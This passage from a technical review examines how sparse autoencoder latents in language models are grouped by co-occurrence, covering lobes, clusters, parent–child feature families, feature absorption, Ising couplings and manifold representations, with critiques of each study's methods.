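Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Geometry of Concepts* whether latents that fire in the same passages also have similar decoder directions. They called their groups of latents lobes, by analogy with brains, where neurons with similar functions often sit close together.

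They used an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The text came from the Pile, a public dataset of web pages, code, scientific papers, chat logs and other sources. They took up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents and divided them into blocks of 256. They counted a latent as firing in a block if its strength exceeded 1 on any token in the block. They then computed an affinity for every pair of latents and applied spectral clustering, setting the number of lobes by hand.

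When Li and colleagues grouped the latents into two lobes, one contained latents that fire mostly on code and mathematics, and the other contained latents for English text. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. They named the lobes by running 10,000 documents through the model, recording which lobe had the largest share of its latents active in each block of text, and comparing the results with the Pile's source labels.

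All five affinities tested produced a lobe for code and mathematics. These were Jaccard, Dice, overlap, phi and the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of blocks in which both latents fire or neither does. The lobes from phi agreed best with the decoder directions.

Li and colleagues tested that agreement in two ways. First, they clustered the same latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured how well these clusters matched the lobes. The match was 954 standard deviations above the average when they randomly shuffled the cosine clusters' labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction and tested it on the 20% of latents they had held out. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its accuracy with random directions.

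These results show that firing and direction are related, but not that two or three is the right number of lobes. If latents were spread evenly along a line, and each fired mostly alongside its neighbours, the line would have no natural breaks. An analyst could still cut it into two, three or ten pieces, and any of these divisions would match the latents' positions far better than shuffled labels would.

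A match can be many standard deviations above chance without being close. When an analyst shuffles thousands of labels, the chance level of agreement barely varies between shuffles, so even a modest real agreement lies many standard deviations above it. To defend a particular number of lobes, an analyst would have to compare it with other numbers, for example by checking which lobes reappear in a different collection of text. Li and colleagues leave open whether SAE latents have one right scale of analysis.

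### Clusters of latents on single tokens

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, counted how often latents fired on the same token, and looked for small groups that fired together. They studied SAEs for GPT-2 Small, including seven for layer 8 that ranged from 768 to 49,152 latents, and Gemma Scope SAEs for four layers of Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2, they ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise.

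Clarke and colleagues built a graph of the latents, weighting the edge between each pair by their Jaccard similarity. At first, weak edges connected almost all the latents, so they searched for a threshold that would leave at most 200 latents in the largest connected group and removed the edges below it. Many latents then had no edges left, and the remaining groups became the clusters. In Gemma, many latents fired on the marker that opens every text, which linked them so strongly that the search settled on a very high threshold, so they left such special tokens out of the count.

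Only a small fraction of latents belonged to clusters. As the SAEs grew wider, that fraction fell and then levelled off, and the clusters became smaller. Many pairs of latents fired together less often than they would have if they fired independently, and some fired together more often. The pairs that fired together more often became less common in wider SAEs. Clarke and colleagues concluded that clustering is mainly a feature of small SAEs, whose latents are coarse, and that most latents can be interpreted individually.

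Two details of the method make the trend harder to interpret. First, about 30 latents were active per token in the wider GPT-2 SAEs, regardless of width. Thirty active latents form 435 pairs, while the number of possible pairs quadruples each time the width doubles, so the average rate of co-occurrence per pair must fall even if the relations between latents stay the same. Only the comparison with independent firing corrects for this. Second, the cap of 200 latents is looser for smaller SAEs, since it is 26% of the latents in the narrowest SAE and 0.4% in the widest. The share of latents in clusters is therefore not directly comparable across widths.

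### Composition and ambiguity

Clarke and colleagues looked through the clusters for ones they could interpret and found two main patterns, which they called composition and ambiguity.

In composition, the meaning of a combination follows from the meanings of its parts. For example, the latents in one cluster in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fire on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of". When both are active, the text usually contains an intermediate expression such as "most of". The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" latent is stronger and "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger. An SAE with no latent for "almost all of" can still represent it as a mixture of these two.

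Some latents that fire together correspond to different uses of an ambiguous word, and more than one is active when the use is unclear. For example, a cluster of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 fires on "how". One latent responds to "how" as a matter of degree, as in "how difficult this issue is", and another to questions such as "How did you guys meet?" When the use is clear, a single latent accounts for most of the activity. For phrases such as "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement, the activity is spread over several latents. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this spread could be used to measure how uncertain the model is about a word's meaning.

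That suggestion needs care because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. The latents on "how" cannot depend on "I train you", the later words that make the phrase ambiguous to a reader, so any uncertainty there must come from the preceding text. One could test the suggestion by comparing the mixture of latents with the model's predictions for the next words.

Composition and competing readings also look alike in the counts, because in both, two latents fire on the same token with intermediate strengths. Someone could describe "most of" as uncertainty between "some" and "all", and only the meaning of the phrase makes composition the better description. Clarke and colleagues told the patterns apart by reading examples, but an intervention could provide stronger evidence. If "most of" is a composition, strengthening the "all of" latent should shift the model gradually towards larger quantities.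 If the latents for "how" are competing readings, strengthening one should make the model continue as though that reading were correct.

Clarke and colleagues expect composition and ambiguity to respond differently to SAE width. A small SAE may have one latent for "red" and one for "circle", while a larger SAE can have a single latent for "red circle", and the composition disappears. They acknowledge that some composition may therefore reflect the size of the SAE and not the model. Ambiguity might persist, since a wider SAE can have latents for more meanings of a word, and several of these may still need to be active at once. Sparsity also seems to matter. For the quantity phrases, an SAE with about 22 active latents per token separated the categories more sharply than the one described above, which had about 80.

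### A hub can hold a cluster together

A cluster can also contain latents that never fire together. In layer 0 of GPT-2, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of eight latents for the days of the week. Seven of them each fire on a different day, so no two of them fire on the same token. They form a cluster only because each co-occurs with the eighth latent, which Clarke and colleagues call the hub.

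On its own, the hub looks like a second latent for Tuesday, but in combination with the others it marks a day name with no space before it, such as one directly after a bracket. An analyst who studied the latents one at a time would have missed this. It is the best argument in the study for interpreting some latents as a group.

But a cluster that depends on a hub is fragile. The SAE has a latent for May, but the corresponding cluster for months omits it because it does not co-occur strongly enough with any other latent. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, a cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" and omits "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise number words from "one" to "ten" and compared its direction with those of the latents. The closest match was the latent for "one", which rarely fires with the others. This latent is therefore linked to the number words by direction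 but not by co-occurrence, and neither result shows how the model uses it.

### One feature or two topics?

A more basic weakness of co-occurrence is that two latents may fire together either because they encode parts of one feature or because they encode separate things that often appear in the same text.

The second effect can be strong. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 documents come from a website where programmers answer each other's questions. One latent responds to questions and answers, and another responds to software. Each fires in 800 of the website's 1,000 documents and in 300 of the other 9,000. If the two latents are independent within each group of documents, they fire together in 640 documents from the website and 10 from elsewhere. Over the whole collection, each latent fires in 1,100 documents and they fire together in 650, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.42 and a phi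 of 0.54. Both values are higher than for the half-overlapping pair in the table, but phi is zero when computed separately for each group.

Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in real text. They ran 5,000 documents from the Pile through Llama 3.3 70B and looked for latents that often fire in the same document but have dissimilar descriptions. Latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software, because the Pile includes many discussions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Latents for biographies co-occurred with latents for categories, because Wikipedia articles list their categories.

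They also created such links on purpose. They added ten artificial documents, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, to 990 others, and pairs of latents for the two properties then stood out in the counts. The model and the SAE stayed the same, so the new association came entirely from the text. This was a success for Jiang and colleagues, who wanted to discover patterns in datasets. But it also means that a different collection of text can produce different groups from the same latents, which matters to someone who wants to learn how a model represents things.

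The same doubt applies to the lobes that Li and colleagues found, because the Pile's sources differ from one another in the same ways as the lobes. The paper's geometric tests partly address this doubt. The SAE's decoder directions do not change with the sample of text, so their agreement with the lobes must reflect something about the SAE or the model. The model may add a common component to every activation in a piece of code, and many latents active in code may include some of it in their directions. That would be a real property of the model, but it would not make thousands of latents parts of a single feature.

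Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use topical links deliberately. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma 2 model and measured the Jaccard similarity of latents within sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. When they laid out the sentence-level graph, latents active in the same chapter tended to lie close together. The layout used no chapter labels, but they had already selected latents partly for being concentrated in particular chapters, which explains some of the agreement. The rest may reflect how the book is organised as much as how the model is.

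Shorter windows reduce the problem. Jiang and colleagues noticed that some pairs of latents co-occur in documents mostly because they fire on the same or neighbouring tokens, often in response to the same concept. They filtered these pairs out as trivial, but someone looking for the pieces of one feature would want to keep them. Two separate features can still fire on the same token because of how language is structured. In news reports, a person's name often begins a sentence, so a latent for names and a latent for the start of a sentence will often fire together. Ising couplings, which estimate how two latents are related when the others are held fixed, can remove some indirect links, but only those that pass through other latents in the model.

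Co-occurrence alone cannot show whether two latents function as a unit in the network, because that depends on their effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) measured how well SAEs and similar methods separate concepts as the correlation between the concepts increased, and then changed the strengths of individual latents. Judged by its activity, each latent corresponded to at most one concept, but changing its strength generally affected many concepts, even if the training data contained them in equal proportions. The researchers concluded that measures based on correlation are generally not sufficient.

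Training can also hide a relation that exists in the data. *Broken Latents* discusses a toy model in which a specific feature never occurs without a more general one, as in the nested pair. SAEs trained on such data can show feature absorption, in which the latent for the general feature stays off whenever the latent for the specific one fires. The two latents would then have an overlap coefficient of 0, even though the coefficient for the features themselves is 1.

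## How are families of broad and narrow latents found?

Co-occurrence can also show which of two latents is broader, because a narrow latent fires mostly where the broad one does, while the broad one also fires elsewhere.

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Ye and colleagues used this asymmetry to search for feature families, each made up of a broad "parent" latent and several "child" latents that fire less often. All members of a family come from one SAE, whereas feature splitting compares SAEs of different sizes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a feature family more loosely, as several neurons that tend to activate together, with no parent required.

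### From counts to a tree

O'Neill and colleagues trained separate TopK SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. Each abstract has a single embedding, so two latents co-occur when both are active on the same abstract. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each latent, and a smaller model used the description to predict which abstracts would activate the latent. The search for families included only latents whose descriptions gave accurate predictions.

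The algorithm starts from two matrices. C_ij is the number of abstracts on which latents i and j both fire. D_ij multiplies their strengths on each abstract and adds up the products. The families come from C, and D serves as a check on them afterwards. To correct for frequency, the algorithm divides each count by fᵢ, the number of abstracts on which latent i fires:

C_ij^norm = C_ij / (fᵢ + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, this is the conditional probability from the earlier table, with one value in each direction. The algorithm discards values below 0.1.

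To illustrate the remaining steps, suppose a latent for galaxies fires on 1,000 abstracts, one for spiral galaxies on 100, one for dwarf galaxies on 80 and one for satellite galaxies on 50. The galaxies latent also fires on 90% of each narrow latent's abstracts. The dwarf latent fires on 15 of the satellite latent's 50 abstracts, or 30%. The spiral latent shares only four abstracts with the dwarf latent and two with the satellite latent, too few to pass the threshold.

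1. The algorithm builds a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents through the strongest links without forming a loop. A tree needs one weight per pair, and the published formulas leave open how to combine the two values. If the larger one counts, all three narrow latents link to the galaxies latent at 0.9. The dwarf–satellite link, at 0.3, would close a loop, so the tree omits it.
2. Each link becomes an arrow from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often.
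3. A latent with no incoming arrow is a root. A depth-first search follows the arrows from each root as far as they go, and the latents it reaches form a family. Here the galaxies latent is the root, and the family has four members.
4. The algorithm removes the parents and builds a new tree. Without the galaxies latent, the dwarf–satellite link enters the tree and gives a smaller family, with the dwarf latent as parent.

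O'Neill and colleagues ran three rounds and merged duplicate families, meaning those whose shared members make up more than 60% of their combined membership. The direction of an arrow depends only on frequency, so a specific method becomes the parent of its general field if astronomers mention the method more often.

### Why ordinary clustering can miss a family

A family is closer to a star than to a clique, in which every member is linked to every other, because the children fire with the parent but rarely with each other. Suppose a parent fires 1,000 times and each of its ten children fires 50 times, always with the parent and never with another child. Of the 55 pairs in this family, the 45 pairs of children never co-occur. The other ten, each made up of the parent and one child, are like the nested pair in the earlier table, with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.05. A method that looks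 for dense groups, or for pairs with high Jaccard similarity, would probably miss this family.

To measure the star shape, O'Neill and colleagues divided parent–child co-occurrence by child–child co-occurrence. For a parent p with a set of children K, their ratio is, in terms of the counts above,

R(p, K) = (average of C_ip over children i) / (average of C_ij over pairs of different children i and j)

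For the galaxy family, a child shares 69 abstracts with the parent on average and 7 with another child, so R is 9.9.

But R can be high even if the latents are unrelated. If the four latents fired independently at the same frequencies, the expected counts would give an R of 13.5, because the parent fires much more often than the children. R would also be 13.5 if the children fired only with the parent but were otherwise independent. R therefore has to be compared with the ratio of the parent's frequency to the children's. The stronger evidence for a family is that its links pass the threshold of 0.1, which is far above chance unless the parent fires on a large share of all abstracts.

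The latent at the centre of a star also does not necessarily represent a broader concept. The weekday cluster that Clarke and colleagues found in GPT-2 is star-shaped, but its central latent marks day names with no space before them.

### What the search found

To score a family, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o write one description of the whole family and predict which abstracts would activate its members. The table rates these predictions by F1 and correlation. F1 combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of actual activations that were predicted. The correlation compares GPT-4o's confidence with the actual activations. A perfect score on either measure is 1, and a family counts as clean if both are at least 0.8.

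| Abstracts | Latents in the SAE | Typical family size | F1 | Correlation | R | Share of latents in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 30% |
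| Machine learning | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 41% |

If no latent belonged to two families, these shares and sizes would imply roughly 140 to 540 clean families per SAE. Most latents belonged to none. The star shape was much clearer in astrophysics than in machine learning. In the largest machine-learning SAE, children fired with each other almost as often as with their parent. In the two smaller ones, activation similarity, checked using D, was about the same inside families as outside them. O'Neill and colleagues report that low-scoring families appeared mostly spurious.

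One family from the largest astrophysics SAE, called "Machine Learning", has eight members:

- Deep learning
- Generative Adversarial Networks
- Transformers
- Artificial Neural Networks
- Artificial Intelligence
- Automation and Machine Learning
- Gaussian Processes
- Regression analysis

The published list does not show which latent is the parent. The members clearly belong to one subject, but they do not form a tidy hierarchy, since artificial intelligence is usually considered broader than machine learning, and deep learning is a use of neural networks. O'Neill and colleagues found a counterpart for every member in the SAE trained on machine-learning abstracts, with cosine similarities from 0.39 to 0.90. This suggests that individual latents recur, but it does not test whether the links between them also recur.

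When they plotted the families using the projection method of Engels and colleagues, they found no circles or other manifolds. Many points lay along straight lines, one for each latent that fired without the rest of its family. They also changed the strengths of whole families in a search engine for papers. Another language model could identify the changed topic about as accurately as when they changed a single latent. Changing a family worked better than rewriting the query in words only when the change weakened a topic. These experiments show that a family can steer a search, but they cannot show that a network uses the family in its own computation, because an embedding is a model's final output.

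### False parents

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that the same normalised count, which they call activation coverage, can link unrelated latents. One parent latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no apparent meaning, yet most of the interpretable latents they considered as its children fired only when it did. Another parent responded to time words such as "today" and "morning", but one of its apparent children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", on tokens where the parent was only weakly active.

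Both examples come from their own type of SAE, in which an assigned child can fire only when its parent does, but they report similar false pairs in other SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues' filter should remove a parent without a clear meaning, but it would not remove the link between time and politics, because both latents are easy to describe.

Cao and colleagues therefore also train a probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be similar to the probe's direction. The time latent and the politics latent failed this test as parent and child.

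### When the parent latent stays silent

Feature absorption can also make the search miss real families, because it removes the co-occurrence that the search depends on. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* demonstrates this with four features in perpendicular directions. Feature 0 occurs on 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each, always with strength 1. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned one latent per feature.

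The researchers then allowed feature 1 to occur only together with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs, which made feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child. The parent's latent now fired at 0.99 when the parent occurred alone. When both occurred, it stayed at zero and only the child's latent fired, at 1.42. The child latent's decoder direction had become a mixture of the two features. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √2, or about 1.41, so this one latent could reproduce both features. Features 2 and 3 were unaffected.

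The table compares the two solutions over 1,000 inputs, counting only the latents for the parent and the child.

| | One latent per feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the parent latent fires | 250 | 200 |
| Inputs on which the child latent fires | 50 | 50 |
| Inputs on which both fire | 50 | 0 |
| Share of the child's firings that include the parent | 1 | 0 |
| Total strength subject to the L1 penalty | 300 | 271 |

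Both solutions reconstruct the inputs equally well, but absorption has the lower penalty and leaves no co-occurrence for the search to find.

*A is for Absorption* proves that partial absorption also lowers the penalty. In the proof, the parent's encoder subtracts a fraction δ of the child's direction, and the child's decoder adds the same fraction of the parent's. Reconstruction stays exact for every δ from 0 to 1, while the total strength on inputs with both features is 2 − δ, so it falls as δ rises. The proof allows the child's decoder direction to become longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, the total still falls over the whole range of δ, but only to 1.41.

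The toy result is less extreme when the parent feature's strength varies. When that strength had a standard deviation of 0.1, the parent latent fired weakly on joint inputs. Its activation was 0.20 at a feature strength of 1.0, 0.10 at 0.9, and zero at 0.75. If this pattern is linear, the parent latent is active on about 98% of joint inputs. An analyst who counts any positive activation would therefore find the family, but one who ignores activations below 0.5 would not.

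Absorption leaves a trace in the decoder. Although the two features are perpendicular, the absorbing latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's. Chanin and colleagues suggest in *A is for Absorption* that such traces, including differences between a latent's encoder and decoder, might help recover hierarchies, but they caution that the encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons.

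### Absorption in trained SAEs

In trained SAEs, the trace of absorption can be much fainter. Chanin and colleagues studied a Gemma Scope latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the initial letter, but it fires about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" latent normally would, so it contributes a similar amount of the letter's direction. Turning it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the latent's component along the probe's direction, turning it off had no significant effect, which is good evidence that the latent had absorbed the "starts with S" feature.

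They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It also occurred in TopK SAEs, the kind that O'Neill and colleagues used. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, so a search for families is likely to miss the most links in the SAEs with the most narrow latents. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the general latents don't activate at all and a single other latent dominates. The tests covered only first letters, so they don't show how often absorption affects families of topics.

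*HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one shared direction replaces the separate children. Suppose k children are active, each active latent adds λ to the loss, and omitting what is specific to a child adds α². Separate latents add kλ in total, while the shared direction adds λ + kα², so the shared direction gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), the boundary that Zhang derives. With only one active child, the shared direction never gives a lower loss. This collapse is therefore mainly a risk for families whose children fire together, unlike those in star-shaped families.

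Forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same weights removed absorption in the four-feature toy model, but the researchers later trained SAEs this way on Gemma 2 2B and still saw similar mixing. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a design that preserves the general latents of small SAEs inside a large one avoided absorption entirely in a toy model.

Another approach is to build families into the SAE, as Cao and colleagues do. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small SAE to each general latent and run it only when that latent is active. At most one of the small SAE's narrow latents contributes at a time. In their example, a latent for marriage has narrower latents for divorce and engagement. The design ensures that narrow latents can fire only when their general latent does and never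 with each other, so this pattern isn't evidence of how the language model organises the concepts.

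## What if the latents of one feature rarely fire together?

When an SAE tiles a circle, latents on opposite sides of it never fire on the same token. A measure based on co-occurrence will separate them unless a hub connects them, as one did in the weekday cluster that Clarke and colleagues found. But if one latent stays off whenever the other is on, the two may represent alternative values of one feature. Bhalla and colleagues group latents with a method that treats both attraction and exclusion as signs that they belong together.

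### Capture, shattering and dilution

The method relies on distinguishing three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. Suppose the manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace. The SAE captures the manifold if one fixed set of at most k latents can reconstruct every point on it to within a chosen error. These latents act as shared axes. In shattering, each latent fires only in its own region of the manifold, so the latents active in one region are almost all off in the next. In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap heavily from region to region, but no set of k latents can reconstruct the whole manifold to within that error.

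Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, good reconstruction implies capture. The SAE must contain k latents whose directions span the subspace, and the absolute cosine similarity between any two of its decoder directions must stay below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is one third for a plane and one eleventh for a six-dimensional subspace. A single pair of near-duplicate latents anywhere in the SAE exceeds this limit. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure for choosing the latents' strengths.

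The definition is too strict for some shapes. A circle centred on the origin lies in a plane, so k is 2. But strengths cannot be negative, so two latents can reach only the points between their directions. Covering the whole circle takes at least three latents, and the earlier example with up, down, left and right used four. A circle away from the origin avoids the problem, because three latents whose directions surround it can all stay active at every point.

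### Couplings between latents

To tell the three cases apart without labels, Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each latent is on (s = +1) or off (s = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. It gives every pattern of on and off states a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The field hᵢ adjusts how often latent i fires, so a large field can account for a latent that is on almost everywhere, without strong couplings to other latents. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ makes it more likely that latents i and j are both on or both off, and a negative one makes it more likely that exactly one is on. If the coupling is zero, latent i gives no further information about latent j once the states of all the other latents are known.

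For two latents on their own, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln( n₁₁n₀₀ / (n₁₀n₀₁) )

Here n₁₁ is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, n₀₀ is the number on which neither fires, and the other two terms are the numbers on which only one fires. The coupling is 1.32 for the half-overlapping pair from the earlier table and 0 for the unrelated pair.

Couplings between latents should be positive when the latents capture a manifold, because they all fire whenever it is present, and negative when they shatter it, because they fire in place of one another. Dilution should produce a mixture, with positive couplings between latents in the same region and negative couplings between latents in different regions. Bhalla and colleagues summarise a group by its signed cohesion, the average sign of its couplings. For example, seven latents that each fire on a different day of the week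 form 21 pairs, all with negative couplings, so their signed cohesion is −1.

Thousands of latents have too many possible on-off patterns to compute the probabilities directly, so the fitting procedure learns to predict each latent's state from the states of all the others. A penalty keeps the couplings small, and a statistical criterion sets the penalty's strength by balancing accuracy against the number of couplings. The Louvain algorithm then looks for communities of strongly linked latents. It uses the absolute values of the couplings, so latents that tend to exclude each other are grouped as readily as latents that tend to fire together. Finally, Bhalla and colleagues run PCA on the activation strengths of each community's latents. A sharp drop in explained variance after the first few components suggests a low-dimensional shape.

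By their own account, capture and shattering both give well-defined communities, while dilution does not, which makes the PCA check necessary.

### Shapes with a known answer

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. They took eight types of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), made six versions of each, and placed these 48 manifolds at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these data points, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

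Capture was best with about four active latents and worse with fewer or more. With more, several redundant latents covered each region. The couplings still recovered the true groups, most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active latents, and the reconstructions from those groups had the right shapes.

The peak at four is surprising because the four manifolds in a data point need, on average, about ten axes in total, and four active latents cannot supply them all. The couplings worked best in a range closer to ten.

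The test is also easier than a language model would be. Bhalla and colleagues count manifolds as in superposition when their dimensions add up to more than the space has. The 48 shapes in the test add up to at most 126 dimensions, and the space has 128, so they are not in superposition by this definition. The success shows that couplings can recover manifolds under these conditions, but it is little evidence that they can do so in a network where manifolds are in superposition.

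### What happens in Llama 3.1 8B?

Bhalla and colleagues trained standard (L1-penalty), TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of the Pile. To obtain manifolds with known values, they ran the model on templates such as "They are {age} years old" and similar sentences about temperatures, colours, days and years.

They then measured how many latents each manifold needs. They added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance, and reconstructed the manifold from the chosen latents alone. Under capture, reconstruction quality would level off once the number of latents matched the manifold's dimension. Averaged over manifolds and SAE designs, it kept rising well past that point, so they placed current SAEs in the dilution regime.

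Their plots of individual latents suggest that dilution includes some orderly arrangements. Most of the SAEs represented years with some latents that respond to the last digit, and so fire once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. In an idealised version with ten digit latents and ten decade latents, each year activates one of each kind. The 90 pairs of latents of the same kind exclude each other and the 100 mixed pairs attract, so the signed cohesion is 10/190, or about 0.05, which the measure would classify as dilution.

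Individual latents also varied between SAE designs. Bhalla and colleagues found weak agreement when they matched latents across SAEs by decoder direction, but strong agreement when they compared activity only on the points of a particular manifold. This is a good argument for studying groups, although the comparison required knowing the manifolds beforehand.

### Nine latents and five measures

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of affinity between latents: cosine similarity of decoder directions, correlation between activation strengths, PMI, conditional probability of firing together, and Ising coupling. A good measure should give high values for latents on the same manifold and low values for latents on different manifolds. Ising coupling and conditional probability separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed.

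This comparison used only nine of the SAE's tens of thousands of latents, three for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperatures). Of the 36 possible pairs, only nine are within a group. The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues picked them with the same stepwise procedure as before, each new latent had to explain what the previous ones had missed, which favours dissimilar directions.

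Conditional probability is zero for latents that never fire together, so it can only have produced clear groups because the chosen latents did fire together. The comparison therefore did not test the case that sets Ising couplings apart, where latents are linked only by never firing together. When latents do fire together, the much simpler conditional probability seems to work about as well.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the full procedure to an entire BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, of which 64 are active on average. It found communities for temperature, colours and political bias, three manifolds they had already built from labelled text. It also found a community they had not looked for, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The latents in this community track the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

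They present this group as a hypothesis the method can generate. Their interventions changed the model's output smoothly, for example from cold to hot, but those interventions moved activations along manifolds built from the labelled prompts and did not use the recovered communities. The results therefore support the manifolds, but the claim that uncertainty forms a manifold in Llama still rests on firing patterns and the shape of a plot. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution".

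### How much text does exclusion need?

Exclusion between rare latents is hard to detect. If two latents each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens and never together, their phi is −0.01, close to the zero expected for independent latents. Independent latents with the same frequencies would fire together on one token on average, and about 37% of such pairs would never fire together.

The Ising coupling responds much more strongly, but to the same limited evidence. The formula above gives minus infinity with no joint firings and exactly zero with one. The penalty used in fitting makes the infinite value finite, and probably close to zero for a pair like this.

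More text helps distinguish real exclusivity from chance, but the amount needed grows quickly as latents become rarer. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs. If all the latents were independent and equally frequent, an analyst would need enough text to expect about 20 joint firings per pair for fewer than one pair, on average, to look exclusive by chance.

| Share of tokens on which each latent fires | Tokens needed |
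|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 |
| 0.2% (the average with 64 active latents) | 5 million |
| 0.01% | 2 billion |

The last figure is four times the amount of text on which Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs.

A shared latent can make the task easier. Suppose the SAE also has a latent that fires on all 700 day names in the sample, and each of seven narrower latents fires on 100 of them. Within those 700 tokens, two independent latents would fire together about 14 times. If two of the narrower latents never do, that is strong evidence that they are not independent, and phi falls to −0.17. The Ising model can use this evidence because it takes the other latents into account, but only if the SAE has such a shared latent.

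Shared latents can also help keep unrelated latents out of the same cluster. A latent for "Monday" and a latent for "the" never fire on the same token, because a token cannot be both words. Since the method clusters absolute values, this exclusion could join the two latents even though they are unrelated. When a general latent for day names is on, it already implies that the token isn't "the", which leaves little for a direct coupling between "Monday" and "the" to explain. Without the general latent, the pair "Monday" and "the" looks much like the pair "Monday" and "Thursday".

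### Does a fixed budget make latents repel each other?

A TopK SAE keeps exactly K latents active on every token, so one latent can fire only if another does not. If the active latents were chosen at random, the ordinary correlation between any two would be −1/(m − 1), where m is the total number of latents. For 32,768 latents this is about −0.00003, too small to matter.

But the Ising model holds all the other latents fixed, which makes the effect of the budget much larger. If K is 64 and 63 of the other latents are on, exactly one of the remaining two must be on, even if they are unrelated. A model that reproduced the fixed total perfectly would need the same strong negative coupling between every pair of latents.

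Bhalla and colleagues give TopK's fixed number of active latents as a reason to reject a Gaussian model, but it is also a problem for the Ising model. The theorem that equates a zero coupling with independence requires every on-off pattern to be possible, and TopK allows only patterns with exactly K latents on.

In practice the damage may be limited, because the penalty discourages millions of small couplings and uniform repulsion would not by itself create communities. The repulsion would still lower signed cohesion, so capture could be mistaken for dilution, and dilution for shattering. Competition in a real SAE is also uneven, since a weakly active latent is displaced mainly on tokens where many stronger ones fire.

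The artificial test is the most susceptible to this effect because it used TopK. Its data also had a budget of exactly four of the 48 manifolds in each point, so any two manifolds occurred together 23% less often than if they had been independent. The search in Llama used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch but lets the number vary between tokens, so the effect there should be weaker. Fitting the same model to an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, which sets no budget, would show how much of the repulsion comes from the SAE.

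### A tiled curve that a model uses

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an Anthropic study by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), provides a much better tested example of latents that fire in turn. It investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the usual width, and work out whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts.

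The latents came from a crosscoder with ten million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that represents several layers at once. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged each latent's activity by the number of characters so far in the line. Ten latents stood out because the activity of each rose and fell over its own range of counts. The ranges were wider further along the line, and two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time.

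They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Reconstructions from the ten latents alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

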